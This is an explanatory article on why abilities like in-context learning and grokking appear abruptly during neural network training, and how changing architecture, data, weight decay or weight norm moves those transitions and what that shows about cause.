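# Moving an abrupt training transition by changing the architecture or the data, and what this shows about its cause

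## What jumps during training, and why try to move the jump?

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, a very large set of numbers, until the network does something useful. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given a stretch of text, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Each training step runs the network on a batch of text, measures how bad the predictions were, and changes the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved those predictions. The usual measure is the loss, which for a single token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 when the network is certain of the right token, and it grows as $p$ shrinks. Researchers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints or snapshots, so that they can later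 test the network as it was at that point.

Loss averaged over a lot of text tends to fall smoothly during training, but particular abilities often arrive abruptly. A model may show hardly a trace of an ability for a long time and then acquire most of it within a short stretch of training. This abrupt change is called a *transition*. If the loss hardly falls for a while beforehand, that flat period is called a *loss plateau*. Transitions make models hard to forecast. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, points out that tests on an intermediate checkpoint give only limited assurance about the finished model.

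Another question is what happened inside the network during the transition. One way to find out is to train again with one thing changed and see whether the transition comes earlier, later or never. A resulting change in when the transition occurs is called a *timing shift*. Most of these experiments concern in-context learning (ICL), in which a model uses information earlier in the input to predict better without any change to its weights, and the induction head, a small mechanism that seems to produce much of ICL.

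### Tokens, layers and attention

After the four-token sequence A B C A, the next token should be B if the text is repeating itself. For example, A could be "Mrs" and B could be "Dursley".

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position instead of overwriting it, so the vector is a running sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, where later layers can read what earlier layers wrote. Because the vector has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, it can hold several pieces of information at once.

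Attention heads, several of which work in parallel in each layer, move information from one position to another. From the vector $x_i$ at each position a head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$, where the matrices $W$ are weights that training sets. The head then scores the query at position $i$ against the key at every position $j$ up to $i$, and turns the scores into proportions that sum to 1:

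$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l)}$$

When $a_{ij}$ is large, position $i$ "attends to" position $j$. The head averages the values, weighted by $a_{ij}$, multiplies the result by one more matrix, and adds it to the stream at position $i$. Queries and keys therefore determine which positions information comes from, and values determine what information is moved. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

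### The induction head, step by step

A model with a single attention layer can make limited use of the repetition in A B C A. Elhage and colleagues studied small attention-only models and found that the one-layer kind amounts to a table of pairs and "skip-trigrams", patterns such as "keep … in mind", where an earlier word makes a certain continuation more likely. Ten of the twelve heads in their one-layer model mostly copied, raising the probability of a token that had already appeared. But such a head promotes B after the second A only if B is a plausible successor to A in text generally, and it would do much the same if the context contained B without any A in front of it.

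A two-layer model can use the order of the tokens. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* attends from each position to the one before it and writes information about that token into the stream. Position 2 then holds information about both its own token, B, and the token before it, A. In the second layer, the *induction head* at position 4 forms its query from the current token, A, and its keys from what the previous-token head wrote.

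| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Match for the query "A"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing useful | no |
| 2 | B | "A came before" | yes |
| 3 | C | "B came before" | no |
| 4 | A | "C came before" | no |

The match falls on position 2. The value there encodes the token B, so the induction head copies B and raises its logit. Elhage and colleagues describe the central trick as shifting the keys by one token, so that a search for A finds whatever token followed A. The procedure doesn't depend on which tokens A and B are, and it works even on sequences of random tokens that were not in the training text.

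Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested this account on two-layer models by replacing the learned attention patterns with idealised ones, and reported the results in a comment published with Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An exact "look one token back" pattern recovered 99% of the increase in loss caused by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, a pattern that matched only exact repeats of A B … A recovered about 65%, and allowing it to match on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. The account therefore describes the previous-token head almost exactly but leaves out some of what real induction heads do.

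The mechanism uses two layers because, in a single layer, the score between position 4 and position 2 depends only on the tokens at those positions and on where they stand. The A at position 1 cannot affect the score, because no earlier head has written it into position 2. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves a formal version of this limit. The task is to output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current one. Any one-layer transformer that solves it on inputs of length $n$ must have a size (heads × vector dimension × bits of precision) that grows at least in proportion to $n$. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and dimensions is enough, and the precision need only grow like $\log n$.

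The proof uses a communication problem between two people. Alice holds a list of $k$ bits, and Bob knows which one he wants. Alice must send her message without knowing his choice, so it needs at least $k$ bits. To turn this into an induction task, we interleave her bits with markers, put a special marker before the bit Bob wants, and end the sequence with the same marker. A transformer that solves the task outputs that bit. In a one-layer transformer, Alice's bits contribute only an averaged vector and a normalising number to a head's final output, and both are the same wherever Bob's marker stands. This summary serves as Alice's message, so it must have room for all $k$ bits. One layer can therefore still solve the task, but very inefficiently on long inputs.

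### What happened in 34 training runs

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through one training run each. The models ranged from one-layer attention-only networks to a 40-layer network with 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning (ICL) with an *ICL score*, written here so that higher means better: the average loss at the 50th token of a text minus the average loss at the 500th. A model that gains nothing from the 450 tokens in between scores about zero.

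The score is in nats, the unit of loss under the natural logarithm. Lowering the loss by one nat multiplies the probability of the right token by $e$, about 2.72. Early in training the models scored under 0.15 nats, so the right token typically got a probability at most 16% higher at position 500 than at position 50. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens the score rose to about 0.4 nats, a factor of about 1.5, and stayed there for the rest of training. Over 75% of the final ICL appeared in that window, which for the large models was perhaps 1 or 2% of the whole run. In the small models alone, the transition came at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. The final score hardly depended on size. A two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter one finished with similar scores because the large model's advantage arises almost entirely within the first few tokens of a text.

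Induction heads formed in the same window. Olsson and colleagues defined them by their behaviour on a repeated random sequence, where the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's logit. Attention to that token, measured in each head, rose sharply at the same time as the ICL score. The loss curve also had a visible bump in this window, where the loss fell faster for a while. This was the only place in training where the curve was not convex. The bump is notable because the curve averages over so many tokens that most new abilities leave no mark on it. The one-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and very little ICL.

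Individual predictions changed as one would expect if the models had just begun copying. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at finishing the name in "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs". An induction head continues A B … A with B, so a model that has just acquired one should wrongly predict "Dursley" here.

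### Two readings of a jump

A sudden rise on a graph might mean two different things. The network may have undergone a *reorganization*, in which a new internal mechanism forms and computes the answer in a different way, as when matching and copying replace a lookup of plausible successors. Or the graph may be a *thresholded readout*, in which the network improves gradually but the measure shows the progress only once it passes some threshold.

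The second is easy to produce. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, and a model's accuracy on each token rises gradually from 50% to 80% to 95%. If the errors are independent, the share of fully correct answers goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%, and a plot of that share alone will seem to show a sudden new ability. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many reported cases of sudden ability arose this way. Barez and colleagues think this explains some cases but not all, since sharp transitions also appear in continuous measures and in the losses on single examples. They write that it is still an open question which transitions in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism.

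The crude version of this objection fails for the induction transition, because the ICL score is a difference of average losses and has no pass mark. A subtler version still applies, which is that a gradual reorganization can change behaviour suddenly. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many heads each developed induction-like behaviour gradually, and their contributions added up to a sharp overall change. *Grokking*, where a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly, also falls between the two readings. A new mechanism does form, but it grows steadily during the plateau, and test accuracy jumps only near the end.

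### Why watching is not enough

Even if induction heads are a new mechanism, their appearing at the same time as ICL doesn't show that they caused it. Within one run, the two curves rise together, and a third event could have raised both. Olsson and colleagues themselves suggest a good candidate, which is that the network may first learn to pass information between layers at this point. That would make induction heads possible, along with other mechanisms that need two heads working together. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) calls the shared timing an "interesting coincidence", and the timing alone doesn't support a much stronger claim.

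The 34 runs are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. All of them except a set of small models trained only on books saw the same tokens in the same order, so their agreement on when the transition happens partly reflects their shared data. The books-only models went through the transition too, which is evidence against a single unusual batch of text being the trigger. Scheduled changes in the training settings don't seem to explain it either, although the small models' learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, around when the transition begins. The timing evidence for the large models is thin, because their 14 or 15 snapshots are a doubling of training steps apart and the window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens spans only one doubling.

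Deleting heads provides stronger evidence. In the small attention-only models, removing the induction heads at checkpoints from the start of the transition to the end of training eliminated almost all of the ICL. This strongly suggests that the heads produce most of the ICL in those models, though no such tests were run on the large ones. It doesn't explain why the ability appeared when it did. As Barez and colleagues note, deleting a head shows that it is necessary at that checkpoint, but it is a stronger claim that the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop. Testing that claim requires interfering with the formation.

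*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a minimal model whose training reduces to 19 quantities, three of which together make up an induction head. When the researchers let only those three change, the loss fell in nearly the same way, but slightly sooner. In this toy setting, changes in the other sixteen therefore did little to delay or speed up the transition.

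Larger networks are harder to separate into parts, and researchers have found several ways to intervene on them. They can change the architecture to build in a step that the network would otherwise have to learn, as Olsson and colleagues did with "smeared keys", which mix each token's key with the key of the token before it. They can hold chosen activations (the numbers that a network computes on its way to an answer) at set values throughout training while the rest of the network learns, a method that Singh and colleagues call *clamping*. They can add a penalty to the loss that discourages some internal structure, such as attention between grammatically related words. They can change the statistics of the data, such as how much more often some items occur than others or how much of the text repeats. They can also change the task diversity, which may mean the number of tasks drawn from one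 family or the number of families in the training data.

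## When is a moved jump evidence of reorganization?

Suppose researchers build part of the induction mechanism into a transformer, and in-context learning then jumps 1,000 steps sooner than usual. A natural conclusion, that the network reorganizes around induction heads at the jump, combines four claims, and the experiment supports some of them much better than others.

| Claim | What it means for induction heads |
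|---|---|
| Necessity | Without the heads, the model would have little ICL. |
| Sufficiency | Once the heads work, the model has ICL, whatever else it has yet to learn. |
| Timing | ICL jumps when it does because the heads form then. |
| Abruptness | The heads themselves form within a short stretch of training. |

A moved jump can support different conclusions, depending on the intervention. If a change prevents the heads from forming and ICL never appears, the heads are probably necessary for ICL. If a model given working heads from the start has ICL at once, the heads are probably sufficient for it. If making the heads slightly easier or harder to form makes the jump correspondingly earlier or later, their formation probably determines when the jump happens.

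Moving the jump provides very little evidence that the mechanism forms abruptly, though. A change that helps a mechanism form will make the jump happen earlier whether the mechanism grows steadily over 5,000 steps or appears within 100. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to measure the mechanism itself at many checkpoints.

A jump that doesn't move can also mislead. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes the problem of overdetermination, where several components could each produce the same effect. Removing any one of them leaves the effect unchanged, so an experimenter who tests them one at a time will conclude that none of them matters. Similarly, a network that cannot form induction heads might acquire ICL at the usual time by some other means. This would show that networks can acquire ICL without the heads, but an ordinary network might still rely on them.

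### A jump that moves without a reorganization

Imagine a network that writes answers of 100 tokens. Its accuracy on each token after $t$ training steps is

$$p(t) = 1 - e^{-t/1000},$$

which rises quickly at first and then ever more slowly. As in the earlier ten-token example, an answer counts only if every token is right and errors are independent, so the score is $p(t)^{100}$.

| Step | Accuracy per token | Answers fully right |
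|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63.2% | about 0% |
| 2,000 | 86.5% | 0.00005% |
| 3,000 | 95.0% | 0.6% |
| 4,000 | 98.2% | 16% |
| 4,975 | 99.3% | 50% |
| 6,000 | 99.8% | 78% |

The score has a long plateau and then a jump, although the network does most of its learning during the plateau. If a change to the training setup doubles the speed of all learning, so that the time constant is 500 steps instead of 1,000, the score reaches 50% at about step 2,488. The jump then happens after half as many steps, even though no mechanism has replaced another in either run.

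For a time constant $\tau$ and answers of $n$ tokens, the score reaches 50% at

$$t_{50} = -\tau \ln\left(1 - 0.5^{1/n}\right).$$

The jump can therefore also move when the network stays the same. With answers of 10 tokens instead of 100, the midpoint comes at about step 2,704. A researcher who changes the data in a way that also shortens the answers could easily mistake the shift for faster learning.

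### Changing one thing at a time

Doubling the learning speed moves the jump without acting on any particular mechanism. The interventionist view of causation in philosophy gives a general account of this problem. It holds that $X$ causes $Y$ if changing $X$ in the right way would change $Y$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains why the way $X$ is changed matters. Suppose an experimenter gives patients a useless drug, and they recover because being treated has a placebo effect. The experimenter controlled who took the drug, and recovery followed, but the drug did not cause it.

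To exclude such cases, the philosopher James Woodward requires an intervention $I$ on $X$, with respect to $Y$, to meet four conditions:

- $I$ alone sets the value of $X$, overriding its usual causes.
- $I$ does not affect $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$.
- Nothing that causes $I$ affects $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$.
- $I$ leaves the other causes of $Y$ unchanged, apart from those on the path from $I$ through $X$ to $Y$.

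In a training experiment, $I$ is the change to the architecture or data, $X$ is the time when the mechanism forms, and $Y$ is the time when the behaviour jumps. Real changes to training rarely meet these conditions. A new attention rule alters weight updates throughout the network, and new data alter what every layer learns. Philosophers call such interventions "fat-handed" because they affect other variables along with the one they target.

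A fat-handed intervention can still be informative if researchers measure its side effects. In *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*, Scheines distinguishes interventions that affect $Y$ directly, which invalidate the inference, from those that affect $Y$ through another measured variable $Z$. With the second kind, researchers can compare cases that have the same value of $Z$. If $Z$ is overall learning speed, for example, they can adjust the learning rate until both versions of the network learn other things equally fast, and then see whether the jump still moves.

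Critics have questioned whether Woodward's conditions are needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account* reports Reutlinger's argument that we could just imagine a small miracle that sets $X$ to a new value. Imagining a miracle may be enough to say what a causal claim means, but it doesn't help experimenters, who must change $X$ by ordinary means. Clamping comes fairly close to such a miracle, since it sets activations directly.

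A single variable may also combine several things with different effects. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give the example of total cholesterol, which is the sum of a harmful kind and a protective kind. In their invented numbers, patients whose total is set to "medium" have an 80% chance of heart disease if the treatment does so with the harmful kind, and a 10% chance if it uses the protective kind. Setting total cholesterol to medium therefore has no single effect. The overall size of a network's weights, which matters a great deal in grokking, is also a variable of this sort.

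Finally, $X$ and $Y$ have to be distinct. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* argues that interventions linking a mechanism's parts to the whole are fat-handed, meaning they change both directly, so the link between them is not ordinary causation. The same problem arises in training experiments when the internal measure overlaps with the behaviour. If researchers identify induction heads by checking whether a model copies repeated tokens, the heads and the copying will appear together by definition. The comparison is more informative if they identify the heads by their attention patterns and test ICL on ordinary text.

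### What makes a shift informative

If a change speeds up all learning, unrelated abilities will appear earlier along with the jump. Researchers can check for this by tracking something that doesn't depend on the mechanism behind the jump, such as how soon a language model learns which words are common. If that timing barely changes while in-context learning appears much earlier, a general speedup is a poor explanation for the earlier jump.

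A researcher could check the intervention itself in a similar way, by comparing it with a matched change. Smeared keys mix the previous token's key into the key at each position, which gives an induction head the access to the previous token that it needs. Mixing in the key of some other earlier token instead would disturb training about as much and add as many parameters, but it would not provide that access. If the jump still moved just as far, access to the previous token would not explain the shift.

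The internal measure should move with the behaviour. If ICL jumps 1,000 steps sooner but the heads form at their usual time, the heads can't have caused the shift. Moving together doesn't prove that the heads caused it, since a general speed-up would also move both. The test is much stronger if a control ability still appears at its usual time.

Predictions matter because almost any change to training will move a transition somewhat, and it is easy to think up a reason afterwards. A prediction of the direction alone has a 50% chance of being right by luck. Predicting how far the jump will move, or that it will disappear under one condition and return under another, is far harder.

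The shape of the curve helps too. In the example above, doubling the learning speed squeezes the whole curve into half the time without otherwise changing its shape. A general speed-up therefore can't explain why a plateau disappears while the rest of the curve stays about the same, but a change in the measure might. If the answers in the example were only one token long, the score would be $p(t)$, with no plateau.

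### Grokking: a jump with a known mechanism

Grokking is a good case for these tests because researchers know in detail what the finished network computes. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing their sum by 113). They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and applied weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each step. The network memorized the training pairs within about 1,400 epochs (passes through those pairs), but it did badly on the other pairs until around epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

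The finished network treats numbers as angles. For a frequency $w = 2\pi k/113$, it turns the inputs $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of $wa$ and $wb$. It then uses trigonometric identities to obtain the sine and cosine of $w(a+b)$, and gives each possible answer $c$ a logit that contains

$$\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The score for an answer $c$ is largest when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113, because adding 113 to a number only adds full turns to its angle. With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as well. The network used five frequencies, whose waves all peak together only at the right answer.

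There is strong evidence that these waves are necessary and sufficient for the finished network's performance. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions that carry the waves to the output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than random guessing (4.73). When they kept only those directions, the loss halved.

To see when this mechanism formed, they computed two progress measures on earlier checkpoints. The *restricted loss* is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the logits, so it falls as the mechanism becomes useful. The *excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when only those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network starts to rely on the mechanism instead of memorization.

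Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorized solution. The abruptness claim is false here because the mechanism took thousands of epochs to form. The timing claim is also more complicated, because a change could bring the jump forward either by helping the mechanism form or by helping the network discard what it memorized.

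These measures depend on the frequencies of the finished network, so researchers can compute them only after training. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet use the measures to predict when a jump will come.

### Weight decay, and a delay without new features

Without weight decay, Nanda and colleagues' network never grokked and its excluded loss never rose, so both the jump and the mechanism were missing. In some runs, dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could replace weight decay. Networks therefore need some form of regularization, but it doesn't have to be weight decay.

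Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, derived how far weight decay should move the jump. They describe the state of the network by its weight norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Suppose the network memorizes its training data at a norm $w_0$ but generalizes only near a smaller norm $w_c$. Once the training loss is close to zero, weight decay of strength $\gamma$ is the only force left, and the norm shrinks as $w_0 e^{-\gamma t}$. It reaches $w_c$ at

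$$t = \frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\gamma},$$

so twice the weight decay should halve the wait. Liu and colleagues found this inverse relation in a small network that learned to imitate another network, and over about two orders of magnitude in a transformer doing modular addition. In the small network, the time needed to fit the training data didn't depend on weight decay at all. Weight decay therefore passes the test of leaving other learning where it was.

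Later measurements agree that stronger weight decay shortens the delay before grokking, but agree less well on how much. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports that grokking took 12,700 steps at a weight decay of 0.1, 4,900 at 0.3 and 2,100 at 1.0, so a tenfold increase in weight decay shortened the delay only sixfold. At 5.0 none of the ten runs grokked, probably because such strong decay also destroys useful weights.

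Even an exact match would not prove that the network had reorganized, because the same law holds in models whose features never change. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, studied linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features of the input. When there are more features than training examples, some combinations of weights can change without affecting predictions on the training data. These combinations keep their random starting values, which cause errors on new inputs. Only weight decay removes these values, and this takes a time proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. Kim found that the delay in modular addition follows the same kind of law.

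Fixed-feature models are therefore a real version of the 100-token example. Their test performance improves long after their training performance, and changing the weight decay shifts when this happens by a predictable amount, but they form no new internal features. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) uses other evidence to distinguish feature learning from this kind of delay. Part of that evidence is the network's kernel, a table of how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. The kernel stays constant if the features are fixed and changes if the network learns new ones.

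### The size of the weights

Researchers can also create or remove the delay between memorization and generalization by changing the size of the weights directly. Liu and colleagues produced grokking on handwritten digits by using only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images and enlarging the initial weights. A network trained on film reviews, with initial weights six times the usual size, memorized its data within 100 steps but began to generalize only after about 1,000. When they instead kept the norm of a transformer's weights small and constant as it learned modular addition, its training and test accuracy rose nearly together.

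*Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) also found that larger initial weights delay grokking. But the values in the learned embeddings, the vectors that represent the inputs, clustered around the same two points, $\pm 0.4$, whatever the initial scale. The scale seems to have affected how long the network took to reach this arrangement, but not the arrangement itself.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) report the most careful of these interventions in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They first let small networks train freely on modular addition and recorded the weight norm at which they grokked. For a given task and weight decay, this norm varied by only 1 or 2% as the amount of training data changed, so it looked very much like a threshold. They then held the norm at a fixed multiple of this value for the rest of training. The comparison runs had the same initial weights, the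 same data, and identical training before the intervention.

All the networks eventually grokked, whatever norm the researchers held them at, so the norm is not a threshold above which grokking cannot happen. Grokking took a median of 1,492 steps at 0.85 times the natural norm, 4,077 at the natural norm, 13,426 at 1.15 times, and 27,925 at 1.30 times. Over most of this range, each increase of 0.1 in the multiple roughly doubled the wait. An eightfold change in the learning rate moved the jump by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2, so the norm's effect is hard to explain by learning speed alone.

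The experiment also shows that a late jump can easily be mistaken for an absent one. None of the networks held at 1.30 times the natural norm grokked within 20,000 steps, and the researchers had earlier taken this to mean that a high norm prevents grokking. Other jumps reported as missing may also be late. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* reports no grokking at a weight decay of 0.01, but under the inverse law the jump would come at roughly 127,000 steps.

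The effect of the weight norm on grokking depended heavily on how Truong and colleagues changed it. When they rescaled the weights once and then let training continue, the norm drifted back and the time to grokking stayed within about 15% of normal. Holding the norm low sped up grokking no more than stronger weight decay would have, so the speedup isn't clearly due to the norm itself. In a transformer with layer normalization, which rescales the activations inside the network, the size of most weights has little effect on the output, and holding any one group of weights at a higher norm delayed grokking at most about twofold.

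Grokking also does not require the weight norm to fall. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) reports grokking in modular arithmetic with no weight decay and a rising norm. Its alternative explanation for the effect of weight scale is that large initial weights let a network fit its training data while hardly changing its features, and the network generalizes only once those features begin to change.

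Truong and colleagues' result is good evidence that the norm controls when the jump happens in their networks, but it doesn't show how. The frequencies of the addition mechanism became more prominent in the embeddings while the norm was falling towards its natural value. However, the researchers did not intervene on the mechanism, so they claim only that the two changes coincided.

### More data and better embeddings

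Nanda and colleagues' network grokked when it trained on 30 to 50% of the pairs, and it grokked sooner with more data. At 60% or above, training and test loss still fell sharply, but they fell together, without the delay. At 10 or 20%, the network had not generalized by epoch 40,000. Training loss fell at about the same rate in all these runs, so extra data didn't simply speed up learning.

The networks that generalized at once learned the same trigonometric method as the ones that grokked, so removing the delay in generalization is not evidence that the network has found a different solution.

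The amount of data also has a stronger effect than other settings. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted a single formula to 297 runs that grokked. Doubling the share of the data used for training cut the time to grok by about three quarters. Doubling the weight decay cut it by about a third, which is less than the inverse law predicts. Doubling the network's width cut it by about a sixth. The formula explains 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the time, so it only roughly predicts any one run.

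One explanation of the data effect is that memorizing more examples takes larger weights, while the general method needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Weight decay should therefore favour the general method once there is enough data. Barez and colleagues report that Varma and colleagues used this explanation in 2023 to predict two effects and then found both. In "ungrokking", a network that has already generalized goes back to memorization when it trains further on too little data. In "semi-grokking", a network trained on close to the critical amount of data makes a late jump to only partial accuracy. If more data only sped up learning, there would be no reason to expect either effect.

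Changing the embeddings can match the intervention more closely to the mechanism. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained networks on addition modulo 113 with four representations of the numbers. When they supplied sines and cosines, the ingredients of the known method, the network memorized and generalized at the same time. With binary digits, it also improved steadily. But the delay and the sharp jump remained when they used an arbitrary code for each number or embeddings from one of OpenAI's text models.

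The text-model embeddings are a rough matched control, because they contain much general information about numbers but don't set up the trigonometric method. Binary digits removed the jump for modular addition but not for modular multiplication, which also hints that the fit to the task matters. The curve also changed shape, from a plateau and a jump to continuous improvement, which a uniform speed-up would not produce.

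Xu and colleagues measured how much each network's kernel changed during training and found much the same pattern with all four embeddings, although only two produced a delay. Grokking also persisted after they carefully tuned the initial scale of the weights. A late start to feature learning, at least as measured by kernel change, therefore can't fully explain the delay.

Good embeddings are hard to design by hand, so Xu and colleagues also took them from a smaller network already trained on the same data. They tested this on a task where the answer depends on only two of 80,000 inputs and the rest are faint noise. A network with 2,048 hidden neurons normally memorized the training examples by epoch 5 but didn't begin to generalize until around epoch 80. The smaller network reached about 75% accuracy, the most its three neurons could achieve, but it still learned which two inputs mattered.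 Xu and colleagues proved that a larger network starting from the smaller network's embedding generalizes without delay.

The transfer changes the large network's starting values and also confines its embedding to a few dimensions. The small network had its own transition near epoch 100, so the slow search for the informative inputs still took place, but in a smaller network that takes less compute to train.

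## Can a one-layer transformer make the jump if it is given the missing step?

Good embeddings give a network part of the solution before training starts. Olsson and colleagues did something similar for in-context learning (ICL) by building one step of the induction head into the attention formula.

The one-layer models never made the jump. This is only weak evidence that ICL depends on induction heads, which normally need two attention layers. A second layer also adds weights, heads and many other ways for heads to work together, and any of these might explain the difference. A better test keeps the model at one layer and supplies only the missing step.

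### Smeared keys

In a one-layer model the key at position $j$ carries no information about the token at $j-1$, which is what an induction head has to match. Smeared keys put that information there directly. Each head uses the key

$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha}},$$

where $\alpha$ is a single trainable number for that head. The formula for $s$, the sigmoid function, keeps it between 0 and 1. At $s = 1$ the head is an ordinary one, and near $s = 0$ each position carries the key of the token before it. The first token has no predecessor and keeps its own key. Queries and values stay as they were. The models had 12 heads per layer, so the change adds just 12 trainable numbers to a one-layer model.

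Smearing the keys also mixes the attention scores:

$$q_i \cdot k'_j = s\,(q_i \cdot k_j) + (1-s)\,(q_i \cdot k_{j-1}).$$

A position now scores well if the query matches either its own token or the one before it, and $s$ sets the balance between the two.

In the sequence X A B C A, the model should predict B next. Suppose the query at the final A scores 10 against the key of any A and 0 against the key of any other token.

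| Position | Token | Score at $s=1$ | Score at $s=0.5$ | Score at $s=0.1$ | Attention at $s=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 2 | A | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.03% |
| 3 | B | 0 | 5 | 9 | 99.9% |
| 4 | C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 5 | A | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.03% |

With ordinary keys, the head splits its attention between the two As and can only copy A. At $s = 0.5$, it gives about a third of its attention to B and the rest to the As. At $s = 0.1$, nearly all of its attention goes to B at position 3. The value there is still B's own, so the head copies B. Training still has to find a small $s$ for some head, queries and keys that match identical tokens, and values that copy the attended token.

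Smearing supplies the step that these models would otherwise have to learn. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of another kind of induction head in GPT-2. In this kind, an earlier head finds the previous A and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. Their models could not use this method because they did not store positions in the residual stream.

### How hard is induction for an ordinary single layer?

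Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer must grow in proportion to its input length to do induction, but their theorem doesn't cover smeared keys. In the proof, Alice summarises her bits without knowing which one Bob has marked. With smeared keys, the key at each bit also contains the marker in front of it, so the attention that the bit receives depends on Bob's choice, and Alice can't prepare her summary in advance.

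The theorem also doesn't fully explain why the ordinary one-layer models failed. It sets a minimum size for a one-layer model that can do induction, where size means heads × vector dimension × bits of precision. For the small models' context window of 8,192 tokens, the proof puts that minimum at no more than about 4,100. Their size is 12 × 768 × 16, or about 147,000, assuming 16-bit numbers, so the theorem doesn't rule out induction in them. There may be a stricter limit, or a solution may exist that training doesn't find. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Bietti and colleagues (2023), who had difficulty training one-layer transformers on an induction task but succeeded with two layers.

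Harder kinds of induction require matching the last $k$ tokens instead of one. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers are enough for any $k$. A smeared key reaches back only one token, so a single smeared head can do only the simplest kind of induction. The tests on two-layer models showed that real induction heads also make some use of the token before that.

### Predictions and results

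If induction heads are the main source of ICL, Olsson and colleagues expected a one-layer model with smeared keys to make the jump, and thought deeper models might make it earlier than usual. If the heads are only one of several major causes, they expected some of the improvement to come early and the rest at the usual time.

The one-layer model with smeared keys made the jump, while the ordinary one-layer model did not. The two-layer model with smeared keys made the jump earlier than the ordinary two-layer model. In both cases, induction heads and in-context learning appeared together.

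Each comparison used an ordinary control model with the same dimensions and training. The runs lasted 10,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens, with a snapshot every 50 steps. Ordinary small models make the jump at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. The paper's graphs show the smeared models making the jump earlier, but the paper gives no number for how much earlier.

The one-layer result is the stronger of the two. The hypothesis clearly predicted that a missing jump would appear, and it did after a change to 12 numbers. The ordinary one-layer model trained for at least three times as long as two-layer models need to make the jump, so it is less likely that its jump was only late, as in grokking.

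The timing result is weaker. The paper's main text says that the jump came earlier in "two-layer and larger models", but its description of the methods says that it presents smeared keys only for one- and two-layer models. There was one run of each model, so the evidence for a timing shift comes from a single pair of two-layer models. Without repeated runs from different random starting weights, it is hard to tell how much of the shift is due to chance. The prediction was also only that the jump *might* come earlier, so finding no shift would have been little evidence against the hypothesis.

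If the jump had another major cause that smearing did not affect, the two-layer model should still show a second rise at the usual time. Olsson and colleagues describe one earlier jump and mention no second rise, which counts against such a cause. But this test would miss another cause that also depends on knowing the previous token, because smearing would bring both forward together.

### What the experiment rules out

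The smeared models and their controls saw the same text in the same order, with the same learning rate schedule. This shared setup weakened the earlier evidence that models with more than one layer jump at similar times, but it strengthens this comparison. The two-layer models still jumped at different times, so the data order and the schedule can't determine the timing by themselves.

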